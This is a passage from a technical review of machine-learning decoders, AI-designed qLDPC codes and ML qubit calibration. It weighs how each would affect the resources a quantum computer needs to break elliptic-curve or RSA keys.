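The full version of AlphaQubit 2 was 9.6 times as fast as the original AlphaQubit at distance 11. Some of the speedup came from newer hardware, because the team timed AlphaQubit 2 on Trillium, a later generation of Google's TPU (a chip built to run neural networks), and the original on an older one. The full version was still too slow for a superconducting chip, needing 30 µs per round at distance 23.

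The team therefore trained a smaller, real-time version. In the simulated tests, it has two main attention layers instead of nine, stores 128 numbers per check instead of 512, and uses a simpler rule for updating them. It is about six times as fast as the full version at distance 11, and on commercially available TPUs it decodes the surface code in under 1 µs per round up to that distance.

It also decoded the color code in real time up to distance 9. The color code is a two-dimensional code that can perform some logical operations with fewer resources. A single fault in it can trigger three checks, so matching, which works by pairing checks, doesn't apply directly. The fastest existing color-code decoder, Chromobius, kept up only at distance 3 and was less accurate. The smaller network lost more accuracy on the color code than on the surface code.

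On the surface code, the real-time version lost a modest amount of accuracy. At distance 11, with simulated noise of 0.15%, its logical error rate was 3.73 × 10⁻⁶ per round, about twice the full version's 1.89 × 10⁻⁶. Raising the code distance by two cut errors at least fivefold in this simulation, so the difference is equivalent to less than half of such an increase. The real-time version was still more accurate than the matching decoders that could run at the same speed.

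The full version also did well on much larger patches. At distance 23, its error rate was 7.3 × 10⁻¹¹, close to that of Libra, a slower decoder that combines many matching solutions and has near-optimal accuracy. This partly addresses the concern that training would run out of hard examples. The network trained on 3 billion simulated runs at this stage, and the team expected it to get very few wrong in the second half of training. It kept learning from the runs it got right, because the training penalty also falls as the network becomes more confident in a correct answer. On the color code at distance 27, however, accuracy fell short of the expected trend.

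All the results beyond distance 7 come from simulation. For distances 3, 5 and 7, Senior and colleagues used recorded data from Google's Willow chip. On this data, the full version roughly matched the original AlphaQubit. The real-time version came close, and beat both Libra and the matching decoder that Google had used in its real-time experiment. The network for this test was somewhat larger than the one in the simulations.

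Memory experiments also rarely test long runs. The team trained the network on runs of up to 168 rounds, then tested it on simulated runs of about a million rounds. The error rate stayed steady at distances 11 and 15 and rose slightly at 19 and 23. A million rounds take about one second on a superconducting chip, but the 23-minute elliptic-curve attack would take more than a billion rounds.

Two gaps remain before AlphaQubit 2 could serve a code-breaking machine. One is code distance. Gidney's design uses distance 25, but at distance 23 even the small network took 6 µs per round and was no longer accurate enough to be useful. Attention is a large part of the difficulty. According to *Hierarchical Decoding for Quantum Error Correction* (2026), the computation it requires grows as the fourth power of the distance, because the number of checks grows as the square and each check is compared with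 all the others. A distance-11 patch has 120 checks and 14,400 pairs to compare, while a distance-23 patch has 528 checks and nearly 279,000 pairs. A design called Mamba replaces attention with an operation that requires computation growing only as the square of the distance. Senior and colleagues expect to close the gap with lower-precision arithmetic, better-optimized code and newer or custom chips. This is plausible, but these changes would have to make the accurate version some 30 times faster.

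The other gap is delay, which the team has not yet tried to reduce. They put it at under 500 µs, not counting the time a real machine would need to read its qubits and send the results to the TPU. A delay near 500 µs would lengthen the 23-minute attack to half a day, as calculated above.

### Splitting the stream among processors

A decoder too slow for the whole syndrome stream can still keep up if several copies share the work. The usual method cuts the stream into overlapping windows. Each copy is responsible for correcting the core of its window and uses a buffer of extra rounds on either side for context. With enough windows decoded at once, throughput can be as high as the budget for processors allows.

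Errors can arise at the boundary between two cores. A detection event there could be explained by a chain of errors through the first core that flips the logical qubit, or by an equivalent chain through the second. Either explanation works as long as the flip is counted exactly once. The answer is wrong if both windows include the flip, because the two flips cancel, or if neither does. Matching decoders can avoid this because they return a list of specific corrections, which a second step can compare and reconcile. AlphaQubit returns only one probability for the whole experiment, so a second step would have no specific corrections to compare.

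Zhang and colleagues noticed that with matching decoders this second step is rarely needed. If the buffers are long enough, disagreements between neighboring windows are much rarer than ordinary logical errors. The buffers must be at least d rounds long to keep the code's full protection. So they trained a network much like AlphaQubit to output one bit for each window, indicating whether errors in the window's core flipped the logical qubit. They took the training labels from a single consistent set of corrections for the whole run, so that the network learned to treat the joins between windows the same way from both sides. Combining the windows then only requires counting the flips, since an odd number means the logical qubit has flipped.

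The decoder is reportedly much faster, keeping up with the surface code at distance 25, within 1 µs per round, on one TPU of the same generation that Google used. On Zuchongzhi 3.2, a superconducting processor in China, it was more accurate at distances up to 7 than the conventional decoders the team tested it against. If the accuracy holds at distance 25, throughput should no longer be an obstacle for neural decoders.

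Decoding in windows doesn't shorten the delay, because the decoder still has to collect enough rounds to fill a window and then decode all of them. Extra processors only keep the delay from growing. Shortening it requires a faster neural network or a faster chip to run the network on.

### Small networks on programmable chips

One such chip is the field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, whose internal wiring engineers can reconfigure after it leaves the factory. An FPGA can run a particular calculation with very little overhead, but it has limited room, so the network has to be small and its arithmetic simple.

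In *Rethink the Role of Neural Decoders in Quantum Error Correction* (ICML 2026), Yan, Li and Du asked how small a neural decoder could be. They rebuilt five common kinds and tested them on surface codes up to distance 9, mostly in simulation but also on Sycamore data at distances 3 and 5. Networks with around 100,000 parameters came close to the best accuracy they could get. To reach microsecond delays on an FPGA, they had to cut the numbers inside the network to four bits each, which allows only 16 different values. Rounding that coarsely after training ruined the network's accuracy, but training with the rounding already in place avoided this loss.

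Yan and colleagues' more provocative conclusion about why neural decoders have been improving is that, for the patch sizes now within reach, the amount of training data matters more than the sophistication of the design. A simple network trained on 10 million samples consistently beat more complex ones trained on the usual, smaller datasets.

The comparison changes both the network and the amount of data, so it doesn't show that a simple network would win with equal data. It does make many published improvements harder to interpret, because a new design introduced with a bigger dataset may owe its success to the dataset. The choice of network still matters. The most basic type, which treats the syndrome as an unstructured list, failed to scale, and the network without built-in structure in the AlphaQubit work failed at distance 11. The most reliable designs looked for local patterns on the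 grid and then combined them over time.

Up to about distance 9, a small network and plenty of simulated data may be enough, which would help with speed, but AlphaQubit 2 suggests that larger patches need a larger network as well. Its training runs are already hundreds of times larger than 10 million samples, yet shrinking the network still doubled the error rate at distance 11 and made the decoder unusable at distance 23.

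*Machine-learning decoders for fusion-based quantum computing in real time* (Barter, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2026), from PsiQuantum and AMD, takes the shrinking further in a decoder for photonic machines, which compute with particles of light. Each weight in the network is limited to −1, 0 or 1 and each signal to two bits, so the FPGA can look up results in small tables instead of multiplying. For a block roughly equivalent to eight rounds of a distance-8 surface code, the paper reports a delay of 6.59 µs and a throughput of one block every 1.56 µs. The delay includes loading the data into the chip and is below the 10 µs that the attack designs allow, but those 10 µs also have to cover other steps. The errors were simulated, and distance 8 is far below 25. Larger versions matched a slow, highly accurate conventional decoder at distances up to 24, but those tests measured accuracy, not FPGA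 speed.

### Calling in a slower decoder when needed

Most stretches of syndrome are easy to decode, so a machine could also use two decoders, an approach called decoder switching. A fast decoder processes every window and estimates its confidence in each result. When that confidence is low, it passes the window to a slower, more accurate decoder.

The two decoders together can keep up if doubtful windows are rare. Suppose the fast decoder takes 0.5 µs per round and the slow one 30 µs. If 1% of rounds need the slow decoder, the average is 0.8 µs, which is fast enough. At 2% it is 1.1 µs, and the backlog returns. In AlphaQubit's simulations at distance 11, discarding the least certain 0.2% of runs removed about 95% of the errors, which gives some reason to expect a low percentage.

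Switching can't catch mistakes that the fast decoder makes with high confidence. It also makes the delay uneven, so a window that is hard to decode just before a Toffoli gate would hold up the computation. Matching decoders already have a similar problem, because they take longer when there are more errors. Senior and colleagues point out that the worst cases can force a matching decoder to fall back on a less accurate method, whereas AlphaQubit 2 takes the same time whatever the errors are.

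### AI agents as hardware designers

AI can also speed up decoding indirectly, by improving the design of the decoding hardware. In October 2026, IBM used AI agents to redesign a quantum decoder. Ivezic (2026), in *AI Chip Design*, reports that the agents cut the decoder's estimated delay 52-fold at a cost of $26.

An earlier IBM study, *Agent Factories for High Level Synthesis* (Bhandwaldar, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), gives an idea of how such agents work, though its test cases were general computing tasks. It used Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent with no special training in hardware. A tool from AMD turns ordinary program code into a circuit. The system splits the program into parts, has agents rewrite each part to run faster, and then solves an optimization problem to find the best combination that fits on the chip. Going from one agent to ten produced designs on average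 about seven times as fast as the starting point.

The 52-fold speedup is an estimate for a design, not a timing from a working decoder. The new design's speed also depends on how slow the original was. If the original took 50 µs, the new one would take just under 1 µs, but if it took 5 milliseconds, the new one would still take 96 µs. Ivezic treats real-time operation as a goal the designs have not yet reached. The price may matter more than the speedup, because at $26 an attempt, an engineering team can afford to try again for every new code, chip and decoder, including decoders that contain no neural network.

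### How good the competition is

Those conventional decoders are already very fast. Union-find, a simpler relative of matching, grows a cluster around each detection event until errors inside the cluster could explain all the events in it. It is usually faster than matching but less accurate. In *Amatlas*, Kasamura, Itoh and colleagues (2026) fitted a union-find decoder for distance 25 onto a single FPGA. At a physical error rate of 0.1%, it averaged 462 nanoseconds per round, less than half of the available microsecond. Gidney's attack design uses the same distance and error rate. *Design of a Quantum Error Correction Decoder Exploiting Temporal Parallelism* (2026) proposes a custom chip that would take about 8 to 10 nanoseconds per round, depending on the manufacturing process.

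| Decoder | Code distance | Time per round | Hardware | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaQubit 2, real-time (Senior and colleagues) | 11 | under 1 µs | TPU | simulation |
| AlphaQubit 2, full (Senior and colleagues) | 23 | 30 µs | TPU | simulation |
| Photonic neural decoder (Barter and colleagues) | 8 | about 0.2 µs, from 1.56 µs per block | FPGA | simulation |
| Union-find (Kasamura and colleagues) | 25 | 0.46 µs on average | FPGA | simulation |

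Ordinary computers may be fast enough to decode errors for slower quantum machines. *IonQ's Real-Time Decoder Runs on a Single Laptop CPU* (Ivezic, 2026) describes an IonQ test in which twelve laptop cores kept pace with a simulated trapped-ion machine of 408 logical qubits. IBM has reported that its decoder ran ten times faster than necessary on standard AMD FPGAs, according to TechNewsWorld's *IBM Makes Quantum Breakthrough With Off-the-Shelf Chips*. Rojas (2026), in *NVIDIA, IBM and Fermilab pair GPUs with quantum chips for error fixes*, reports that NVIDIA announced a new decoding algorithm in November 2026 that it says is up to 13,000 times faster than existing methods. That figure is hard to use without knowing which methods NVIDIA compared it with and how accurate they were.

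So a code-breaking machine probably doesn't need AI to avoid a backlog. A neural decoder that runs fast enough would improve accuracy and therefore somewhat reduce the number of physical qubits needed. How much of the 12% saving estimated earlier would remain in a running machine depends on how much accuracy the decoder keeps at that speed. At distance 11, it keeps most of it. At distance 25, no neural decoder has yet been shown to combine the accuracy with a short delay in the same system.

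### Decoding on a running machine

Far fewer teams have connected a decoder to a working quantum processor. Google did so in its 2024 experiment, with a matching decoder on a distance-5 patch of the 72-qubit chip. The decoder's results lagged the chip by 63 µs on average, and the lag didn't grow over a million rounds of 1.1 µs each. This was a memory experiment, so no later operation had to wait for the decoder. If each of 90 million Toffoli gates in sequence had to wait 63 µs, the delays would add up to more than an hour and a half.

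The connection can take up much of that time. *Real-time BP decoding of a high-rate QEC code* (2026) describes an FPGA decoder whose network link alone added 34 µs. Better links could cut this to hundreds of nanoseconds. Without them, a faster decoder would make little difference to the total time.

In December 2026, Quantinuum decoded errors during a computation on logical qubits. *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Ur Rehman, 2026) reports that the company used NVIDIA GPUs linked to its Helios machine, and that the computation used a universal set of logical operations, from which any quantum program can be built. Helios uses trapped ions, so its decoder had far more time per round than a superconducting chip would allow. IBM, NVIDIA and the US laboratory Fermilab plan to put GPUs next to IBM's superconducting machines, where a decoder has about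 a microsecond per round.

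## Decoders and machine search for codes that use fewer qubits

A more accurate decoder might reduce the number of physical qubits the surface code needs by 12%, but switching to a different code can reduce it by more than 90%. At distance 18, the surface code needs 647 physical qubits for each logical qubit. IBM's two-gross code has the same distance but needs only 48, since it stores 12 logical qubits using 288 data qubits and 288 check qubits.

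The two-gross code is a quantum low-density parity-check code, or qLDPC code. "Low-density" means that each check involves only a few qubits and each qubit takes part in only a few checks. This is true of the surface code too, but there the checks connect only neighbours, and each logical qubit has a patch to itself. If checks can also connect distant qubits, many logical qubits can share one block. A common score for a code with n data qubits, k logical qubits and distance d is

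$$Q = \frac{k\,d^2}{n}$$

A surface-code patch holds one logical qubit in d² data qubits, so it scores 1 at any size. The two-gross code scores 13.5.

Two codes with the same distance can have different error rates, so simulations give a better comparison than distance alone. Higgott, Sayginel and colleagues simulated codes for a machine built from flat modules of around 100 qubits, with long-range links only at the modules' edges, in *Low-Overhead Quantum Error Correction with Boundary-Connected Planar Modules* (2026). They set the noise level at 0.1% inside a module and 1% for operations between modules. To reach a logical error rate of 10⁻¹⁰, one of their codes needed a tenth as many physical qubits per logical qubit as the surface code. They project that a larger code of a related type would need 36 physical qubits per logical qubit at distances of 20 to 24, where the surface code needs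 over 1,000.

The tenfold saving was achieved with a decoder based on matching, so a better code can save qubits without AI. But matching worked only because that code is closely related to the surface code. The projected figure of 36 is for a code related to the color code, and the team trained a variant of AlphaQubit to decode it.

### Why these codes waited for decoders

In most qLDPC codes, as in the color code, a single fault can trigger three or more checks of the same type, so a matching decoder can't simply pair them up.

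The standard alternative is belief propagation. The decoder estimates how likely each qubit is to have an error, adjusts the estimates to fit each check, and repeats until they settle. This works very well for the classical codes used in modern communications. In a quantum code, though, different sets of errors can produce the same syndrome and have the same effect on the logical qubits. If two such sets are equally likely, the decoder rates the qubits in both as equally likely to have errors. Correcting either set would work, but the estimates may swing back and forth or settle on a mixture that doesn't fit the syndrome.

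A second, slower step can force a consistent answer. The usual combination, BP+OSD, does this with linear algebra. A search-based decoder called Tesseract is close to optimal, but can take up to a second on a single run. Gu, Bonilla Ataides and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalable Neural Decoders for Practical Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* that classical low-density codes had a similar history. Robert Gallager published them in the early 1960s, but engineers made little use of them for three decades, until practical decoders arrived.

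### A convolutional decoder and the waterfall

Gu and colleagues' decoder, Cascade, is a convolutional neural network. For each check in each round, it takes in a yes-or-no value for whether the result changed, and turns that value into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates every check's list using the lists from nearby checks and from the rounds just before and after. The update rules are the same everywhere in the code but depend on direction, because a neighbour in time carries different information from a neighbour in space. Information takes about d layers to cross the whole code. For each logical qubit, the network then averages over the relevant data qubits and outputs the probability that the logical qubit flipped.

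Belief propagation also works by local updates, but with fixed rules. Cascade learns its rules from examples, so it can learn to break the ties that leave belief propagation stuck.

The network was trained only on simulated data. For the qLDPC codes, the training noise was fixed at 0.55%, where logical errors are common. The network stayed accurate at much lower noise, where logical errors are up to ten million times rarer. This is encouraging for the problem of running out of hard examples, because Peters had tried training with extra noise only on very small codes, while Cascade's largest code has distance 18.

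The team tested three codes from IBM's bivariate bicycle family, each storing 12 logical qubits. They have 72, 144 and 288 data qubits and distances of 6, 12 and 18, respectively. The largest is called the two-gross code. With the 144-qubit code and physical errors at 0.1%, Cascade reached a logical error rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per logical qubit per round. That is about 4,000 times lower than the rate with BP+OSD and 17 times lower than the rate with Relay, an improved form of belief propagation. With the 288-qubit code, Cascade reached about 10⁻¹⁰ even with physical errors at 0.2%.

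These rates are lower than the code distance would suggest. The usual formula assumes that most logical errors come from the smallest sets of faults that can cause one. A fuller estimate of the logical error rate ε adds up the contributions from harmful sets of every size w:

$$\varepsilon \approx \sum_w N_w\,p^w$$

Here N_w is the number of harmful sets of w faults, meaning sets that make the decoder fail, excluding any that contain a smaller harmful set. For the 144-qubit code, the smallest harmful sets have about six faults. At a physical error rate of 0.2%, a given set of 11 faults is about 30 trillion times less likely than a given set of six. But there can be so many more harmful sets of 11 that they cause most of the failures.

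In that regime, which Gu and colleagues call the waterfall, the logical error rate falls roughly as p¹¹, so halving the physical error rate p cuts logical errors about 2,000-fold. At very low noise, the rare small sets of faults cause most logical errors, and the rate falls only as about p^6.4, so halving p cuts logical errors about 84-fold. BP+OSD never shows the p¹¹ decline because it fails on too many small sets of faults that a better decoder would correct.

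The waterfall means that smaller codes may be good enough and estimates based on distance alone can be too pessimistic. It also makes extrapolation risky, because extending the steep part of the curve would give error rates that are too low once the slope flattens.

Even a logical error rate of 10⁻¹⁰ is too high for an attack. A machine storing 1,200 logical qubits at that rate would have an error about every 8 million rounds, and the 23-minute elliptic-curve attack lasts more than a billion rounds. The 288-qubit code should do much better at 0.1% than at 0.2%, but the lowest logical error rate in the simulations was about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. A neural decoder is not guaranteed to correct every small set of errors, so the logical error rate could level off somewhere below that.

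Cascade takes about 40 µs per round on one NVIDIA H200 GPU, which is fast enough for atoms and ions but not for superconducting chips. When it decodes many runs together, its throughput is 3,000 to 100,000 times that of existing decoders, although the team ran those decoders on a single processor thread and Cascade on a GPU.

Cascade also works on the surface code, where it reached a logical error rate of about 10⁻⁹ at distance 15. Plain matching needed distance 19, so Cascade used nearly 40% fewer qubits. This saving is much larger than AlphaQubit's 12%, but it is relative to plain matching. At 0.2% noise, the suppression factor Λ was 5.0 for plain matching, 7.8 for correlated matching and 8.4 for Cascade. By the formulas used earlier, switching from correlated matching to Cascade saves only about 7% of the qubits. Correlated matching, which doesn't use a neural network, therefore provides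 most of the 40% saving.

### NVIDIA's pre-decoder for the color code

The color code is easier to build than most qLDPC codes because its checks connect only neighbours on a flat chip. At a given distance it needs (3d² − 1)/2 physical qubits, about three-quarters as many as the surface code. Engineers have mostly avoided it because its decoders are slower and less accurate, so in practice it needs a larger distance to reach the same error rate.

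In July 2026, researchers at NVIDIA described a way to improve color-code decoding in *Fast and accurate AI-based pre-decoders for color codes*. A small convolutional network uses the detection events in a limited neighbourhood to propose corrections to data qubits and to misread checks. Software applies these corrections and works out which events remain, and Chromobius, the standard color-code decoder, handles those. At a physical error rate of 0.1%, the network can clear more than 99% of the events. The combination can be more accurate than Chromobius alone, and faster because Chromobius has fewer events to process.

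At distance 31 and a physical error rate of 0.3%, the combination had a logical error rate 347 times lower than Chromobius alone and ran 7.33 times faster. The test used a simple simulated noise model in which a single parameter set every operation's failure rate and failures were random flips, with no leakage or cross-talk.

Chromobius was a weak baseline at that noise level. The NVIDIA team found that a distance-13 patch of 253 qubits with the pre-decoder beat a distance-31 patch of 1,441 qubits without it. At distance 13, the pre-decoder cut errors by a factor of at most 5.6, so going from distance 13 to 31 with Chromobius alone must have cut them by less than that, which is very little for nearly six times as many qubits. Much of the 347-fold gain comes from making larger patches useful again. Other decoders, including AlphaQubit 2 and the slower VibeLSD, are also more accurate than Chromobius,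 and the 347-fold gain is not measured against them.

Decoding time fell from 577 µs per round to 79 µs, which is still too slow for a superconducting chip. At 0.1% noise, the best version took about 23 µs. Unlike AlphaQubit 2, the pre-decoder returns specific corrections, which makes it easier to decode a long computation in windows.

For storing data, the surface code still needed fewer physical qubits than the color code to reach the same logical error rate, even when only the color code used a pre-decoder. The color code could therefore save qubits in an attack only through its more efficient logical operations.

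### Letting machines design the code

A qLDPC code is a list of which qubits each check involves, and there are far too many possible lists to try them all. Mathematicians usually narrow the choice to a family with a short recipe, and a computer then tries different settings. Reinforcement learning has found some small codes this way. In 2026 several groups turned to language models, which can change the recipe as well as its settings. IBM used them to search for bicycle codes, and *Large-Language-Model Discovery of Quantum LDPC Codes through Structured Concept Evolution* (2026) applied them to a broader family called lifted-product codes.

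Qian and Li (2026) searched more broadly still in *Multi-agent discovery of practical quantum LDPC codes*. Their AI agents write short programs, each of which generates a family of codes of different sizes. Three "researcher" agents with different specialities propose ideas and criticize each other's. A "curator" agent records which design choices seem to help, with the evidence for and against each, and sets tasks for "worker" agents that write and revise the programs. The codes can have up to 400 data qubits. Each check can involve at most 10 qubits, and each qubit can take part in at most 10 checks, because checks that involve more qubits are harder to carry out.

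A program that the agents can't change scores the results by kd²/n. Counting the logical qubits (k) is quick, but finding the distance (d) is slow. An undetectable error on 20 qubits shows that the distance is at most 20, but proving that it is exactly 20 requires ruling out every smaller undetectable error. The program therefore estimates the distance from the smallest undetectable error it has found, and caps the distance used in the score so that a poorly tested code can't win. Promising codes get up to a hundred times as much testing. Qian and Li then proved the distances of the best codes with a separate exact method.

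Some of the codes the agents found beat the best previously known. With each check limited to seven qubits, their best code stored 16 logical qubits in 288 data qubits at distance 18. The two-gross code, whose checks involve six qubits, stores 12 at the same size and distance. With a limit of 10, a code with 28 logical qubits in 234 data qubits set another record, scoring 38.8. The agents also set a record at nine, but it is of little practical use because their code at eight scored higher (30.6 against 20.25) with checks on fewer qubits. At eight, they came close to the best known code but did not beat it. At six, their best code scored 14.3, below an earlier code's 15.25.

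So the agents are competitive with earlier searches and sometimes better, but their improvements are modest compared with the jump from the surface code to the two-gross code, which people designed. Qian and Li have tested the new codes only in an easy simulation, which included errors on the data qubits but assumed that every check worked perfectly. Most of the codes they tested did about as well as existing bicycle codes, and one did better. On real hardware, a check on ten qubits takes more operations than a check on six, and each operation can introduce errors. A high score also doesn't show that a code is easy to compute with.

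### Breaking a key with 10,000 atoms

The best-known use of a machine-designed code is in a proposed attack on encryption. In March 2026, researchers at Caltech and the startup Oratomic estimated that a quantum computer with 10,000 to 26,000 atoms could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. Their paper, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026), describes a machine that holds neutral atoms in laser beams and moves them during the computation. The machine can bring distant atoms together, which gives qLDPC codes the long-range connections they need without wiring.

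Most logical qubits stay in a dense memory block. The machine transfers a few at a time to a smaller "processor" block, operates on them and moves them back. Other zones prepare the special states for Toffoli gates and hold the spare atoms that logical operations need.

| Design | Key | Atoms | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 256-bit elliptic curve | 9,739 | almost 3 years |
| Balanced | 256-bit elliptic curve | 11,961 | 264 days |
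| Parallel | 256-bit elliptic curve | about 26,000 | about 10 days |
| Parallel | 2,048-bit RSA | about 102,000 | 97 days |

The running times assume one round of checks per millisecond. In the balanced design, a Toffoli gate takes about 253 rounds, or a quarter of a second, so the 90 million gates in Google's circuit take 264 days. The parallel design runs up to 130 gates at once, but Cain and colleagues call its figures preliminary. That design depends on codes they had not yet published, and earlier simulations covered only about ten of the parallel operations it needs at a time.

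The smaller designs need physical error rates slightly below the usual 0.1%. For a 90% chance of success, the balanced design needs a rate of 0.07%. With a larger memory code, it can tolerate 0.093% but needs 13,255 atoms in total. The smallest design runs almost four times as long, so it would need an even lower error rate.

The logical error rates at these noise levels are extrapolated from simulations at higher noise. Cain and colleagues tried to be cautious by using a shallower slope where their data fell more steeply than the code distance allows at low noise. But they know only upper limits on their codes' distances. If the true distance is smaller, the error rate could flatten out earlier than they expect, as in the waterfall described above.

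The hardware doesn't yet exist. Physicists have trapped 6,100 atoms at once without computing on them, and have run error-corrected operations on up to about 500. Those experiments needed several milliseconds per round. The 10-day attack would take 864 million consecutive rounds, and the machine would have to replace lost atoms as it ran. In Quanta Magazine's *New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever* (2026), Jeff Thompson, a physicist at Princeton who runs a competing company, calls the assumptions about speed "aggressive". Mark Saffman of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who also works for a competitor, wants to see a million rounds on 100 or 1,000 qubits first.

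### How much of the estimate rests on AI

According to the paper's appendices, a computer search assisted by a language model found all three memory codes and the processor code for the balanced design. The search worked within the lifted-product family, which the mathematicians Pavel Panteleev and Gleb Kalachev introduced years earlier. Each memory code comes from a grid of three rows and seven columns, and each entry is a number that sets how far to shift a row of atoms. For the middle-sized code, each entry can take 75 values, so there are about 10³⁹ possible grids. The family's formulas fix the size of the code and guarantee most of its logical qubits, so the search had to find 21 numbers that also give a large distance.

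A similar search designed the decoder, which runs five copies of an existing decoder based on belief propagation, each with slightly different settings, and keeps the most likely answer that fits the syndrome. The new decoder is not a neural network.

People designed most of the rest, including the method for operating on logical qubits inside a shared block, the factories for the special states, and Google's attack circuit. The smallest design also uses a processor code from earlier work, which encodes 10 logical qubits in 248 data qubits.

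Comparing the AI-found memory with that older code gives a rough estimate of how many atoms it saves. Storing 1,200 logical qubits in the older code would take 120 blocks of 367 atoms each (Cain and colleagues count the data qubits and half of the check qubits, which the machine reuses). The memory would then need 44,040 atoms instead of 5,913, and the smallest machine would need about 48,000 instead of 9,739. The new code therefore reduces the smallest machine's atom count by up to a factor of five. AI's contribution is probably smaller, because people could have looked for good lifted-product codes with an ordinary search.

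In Ostrovsky (2026), *AI Helped Spark a Quantum Breakthrough. The World 'Is Not Prepared'*, Robert Huang, who led the AI work, says that the team's key algorithms were at first about 1,000 times worse, too poor for the design to work. He then tried OpenEvolve, an open-source tool that has language models repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best versions. Without it, he thinks, the team would have tried a few ideas, concluded that the plan was impossible and given up. His co-author John Preskill says that people still drove the research by asking the right questions and guiding the AI. The team spent months checking the result.

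Further improvements in codes would now shrink this machine only slowly. *Quantum error correction at ultra-low overhead* (2026) introduced codes that store more than 0.5 logical qubits per data qubit, compared with about 0.28 in the memory that Cain and colleagues used. But memory takes up only about 60% of the smallest design, and Cain and colleagues expect higher-rate codes to halve the total number of qubits at best. They see more room to cut the running time by using faster hardware and doing more operations at once.

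## Calibrating and controlling qubits with machine learning

The attack designs described so far assume that almost every operation fails no more than about 0.1% of the time. Reaching that rate takes both good hardware and good settings. Each superconducting qubit responds to microwave pulses at its own frequency, and small manufacturing flaws make the frequencies differ even between qubits of identical design. Calibrating a qubit means finding that frequency, the strength and shape of the pulse that flips the qubit, and the frequency and power of the signal that reads it out.

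The measurements depend on one another, so an early mistake spoils all the measurements after it. *Case Study* (Yankelevich, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order for a new chip at MIT. Each qubit has a resonator beside it, a small circuit whose frequency shifts with the qubit's state. Experimenters find the resonator first, because they read the qubit through it. They then sweep a second signal until the qubit responds, which gives the qubit's frequency. Next they vary the strength of a pulse at that frequency, which makes the qubit swing back and forth between 0 and 1. They use the strength that takes it exactly from one to the other as the setting for a bit flip. Further measurements refine the frequency and time how long the qubit keeps its state.

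Google's most recent distance-7 experiment had 2,657 adjustable settings for 97 qubits, or about 27 each. At the same ratio, Gidney's 900,000-qubit machine for breaking RSA would have around 25 million. In a test described in *Vibe Calibration* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), an expert took 14.3 minutes per qubit, not including calibration of the operations that link two qubits. At that pace, calibrating 900,000 qubits one after another would take more than 24 years.

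The right settings also change, because temperatures drift and microscopic defects in the chip's materials move in and out of a qubit's frequency range. *Optimizing quantum gates towards the scale of logical qubits* (Klimov, Bengtsson and colleagues, 2023) reports that badly performing operations emerge on timescales from seconds to months.

Experimenters now deal with drift by stopping the computation and recalibrating, which destroys the stored data. That is fine for a memory experiment lasting a fraction of a second, but one run of Gidney's attack lasts 12 hours, and the balanced atom design needs 264 days. Engineers could move logical qubits elsewhere while they recalibrate a patch, but this would take extra qubits and time. Ignoring the drift would be worse, because at distance 25 the logical error rate grows roughly as the 13th power of the physical error rate. A 10% rise in physical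 errors multiplies logical errors by about 3.5, and a 20% rise by nearly 11.

### Choosing frequencies for a whole chip

Engineers can tune each qubit's frequency on Google's chips. The choice affects nearly every kind of error, and a frequency that avoids one problem often makes another more likely. Neighbouring qubits with similar frequencies disturb each other, and a qubit whose frequency is close to a defect's loses its energy. Low frequencies make a qubit more sensitive to magnetic noise, and large jumps in frequency distort the control pulses.

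Klimov and colleagues worked on a Sycamore chip with 68 qubits. Each qubit needs a frequency for when it is idle, and each of the 109 linked pairs needs one for when they interact, making 177 in all. With only ten options for each, there would be 10¹⁷⁷ combinations. The team therefore built a model that estimates the total error for any set of frequencies F, so that most candidates never have to run on the chip:

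$$E(F) = \sum_{g}\sum_{m} w_{g,m}\,\epsilon_{g,m}(F)$$

Here g runs over the operations and m over the known causes of error. Each ε comes from physics and measurements of the chip. The weights w, which measure how much each cause matters in practice, are trained on test results. The sum has about 40,000 terms but only 16 trained weights, so there is little risk of fitting noise.

An optimizer called Snake then searches for good frequencies. It starts at one point on the chip, chooses a few neighbouring frequencies together, fixes them, and moves on to the next few. How many it chooses at a time makes a large difference.

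| Frequencies chosen together | Search time | Median error per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| none (random choice) | – | 1.67% |
| 1 | 6 seconds | 0.98% |
| up to 5 | 130 seconds | 0.72% |
| all 177 | 6,500 seconds | 1.08% |

A cycle here is a layer of single-qubit operations followed by a layer of two-qubit operations. Choosing one frequency at a time misses the trade-offs between neighbours, while choosing all 177 together is too hard a search even with nearly two hours to run. Choosing them in small groups works because qubits mostly affect others nearby, so the work should also grow only in proportion to the size of the chip. When performance later deteriorates in a few places, Snake can choose new frequencies for just those places, which is typically more than ten times faster than starting again.

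Klimov and colleagues report that Snake reduced errors about 3.7-fold overall compared with random frequencies, and simulations suggest a similar benefit for a distance-23 patch of 1,057 qubits. This comparison measures the benefit of choosing frequencies carefully, not AI's advantage over an expert. Snake also relies only modestly on learning, since people supplied nearly all of the physics. But Google has depended on it for years. *The Snake Optimizer for Learning Quantum Processor Control Parameters* (2020) describes its use on the 53-qubit Sycamore chip, in the experiment that Google presented as the first in which a quantum computer outperformed ordinary ones.

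Some of the codes that need fewer qubits would make this problem harder. According to *Suppressing Frequency Collisions in a Quantum Processor* (2026), every additional connection adds constraints on a qubit's frequency, and many qLDPC codes need more connections per qubit than the surface code. *Topology-Aware Block Coordinate Descent for Qubit Frequency Allocation of Superconducting Quantum Processors* (2026) presents one of the newer optimizers, but reports results only from simulation.

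### Steering by the error signal

A running error-correction code constantly produces information about how well the chip is working. If a pulse drifts out of tune, the results of nearby checks change more often. In *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (2025), Google's researchers used these changes, called detection events, to adjust the settings without separate calibration measurements.

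Their learning agent is simpler than the neural networks used for decoding. It keeps a best guess for each setting and a range around it to explore. In each training step, or epoch, it draws 40 sets of values, each slightly different from the best guess in every setting. The chip runs 100,000 rounds of checks with each set. Software counts the detection events, and the agent moves its best guess a little towards the sets that produced fewer.

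The agent can change more than 1,500 settings at once and still identify which changes helped, because each check responds only to operations near it. In the distance-5 experiment, the agent learned from 97 event rates, each of which depended on about 302 of the 1,582 settings. Each setting affected only about 18 of the rates, so the agent could ignore most of the chip when evaluating it.

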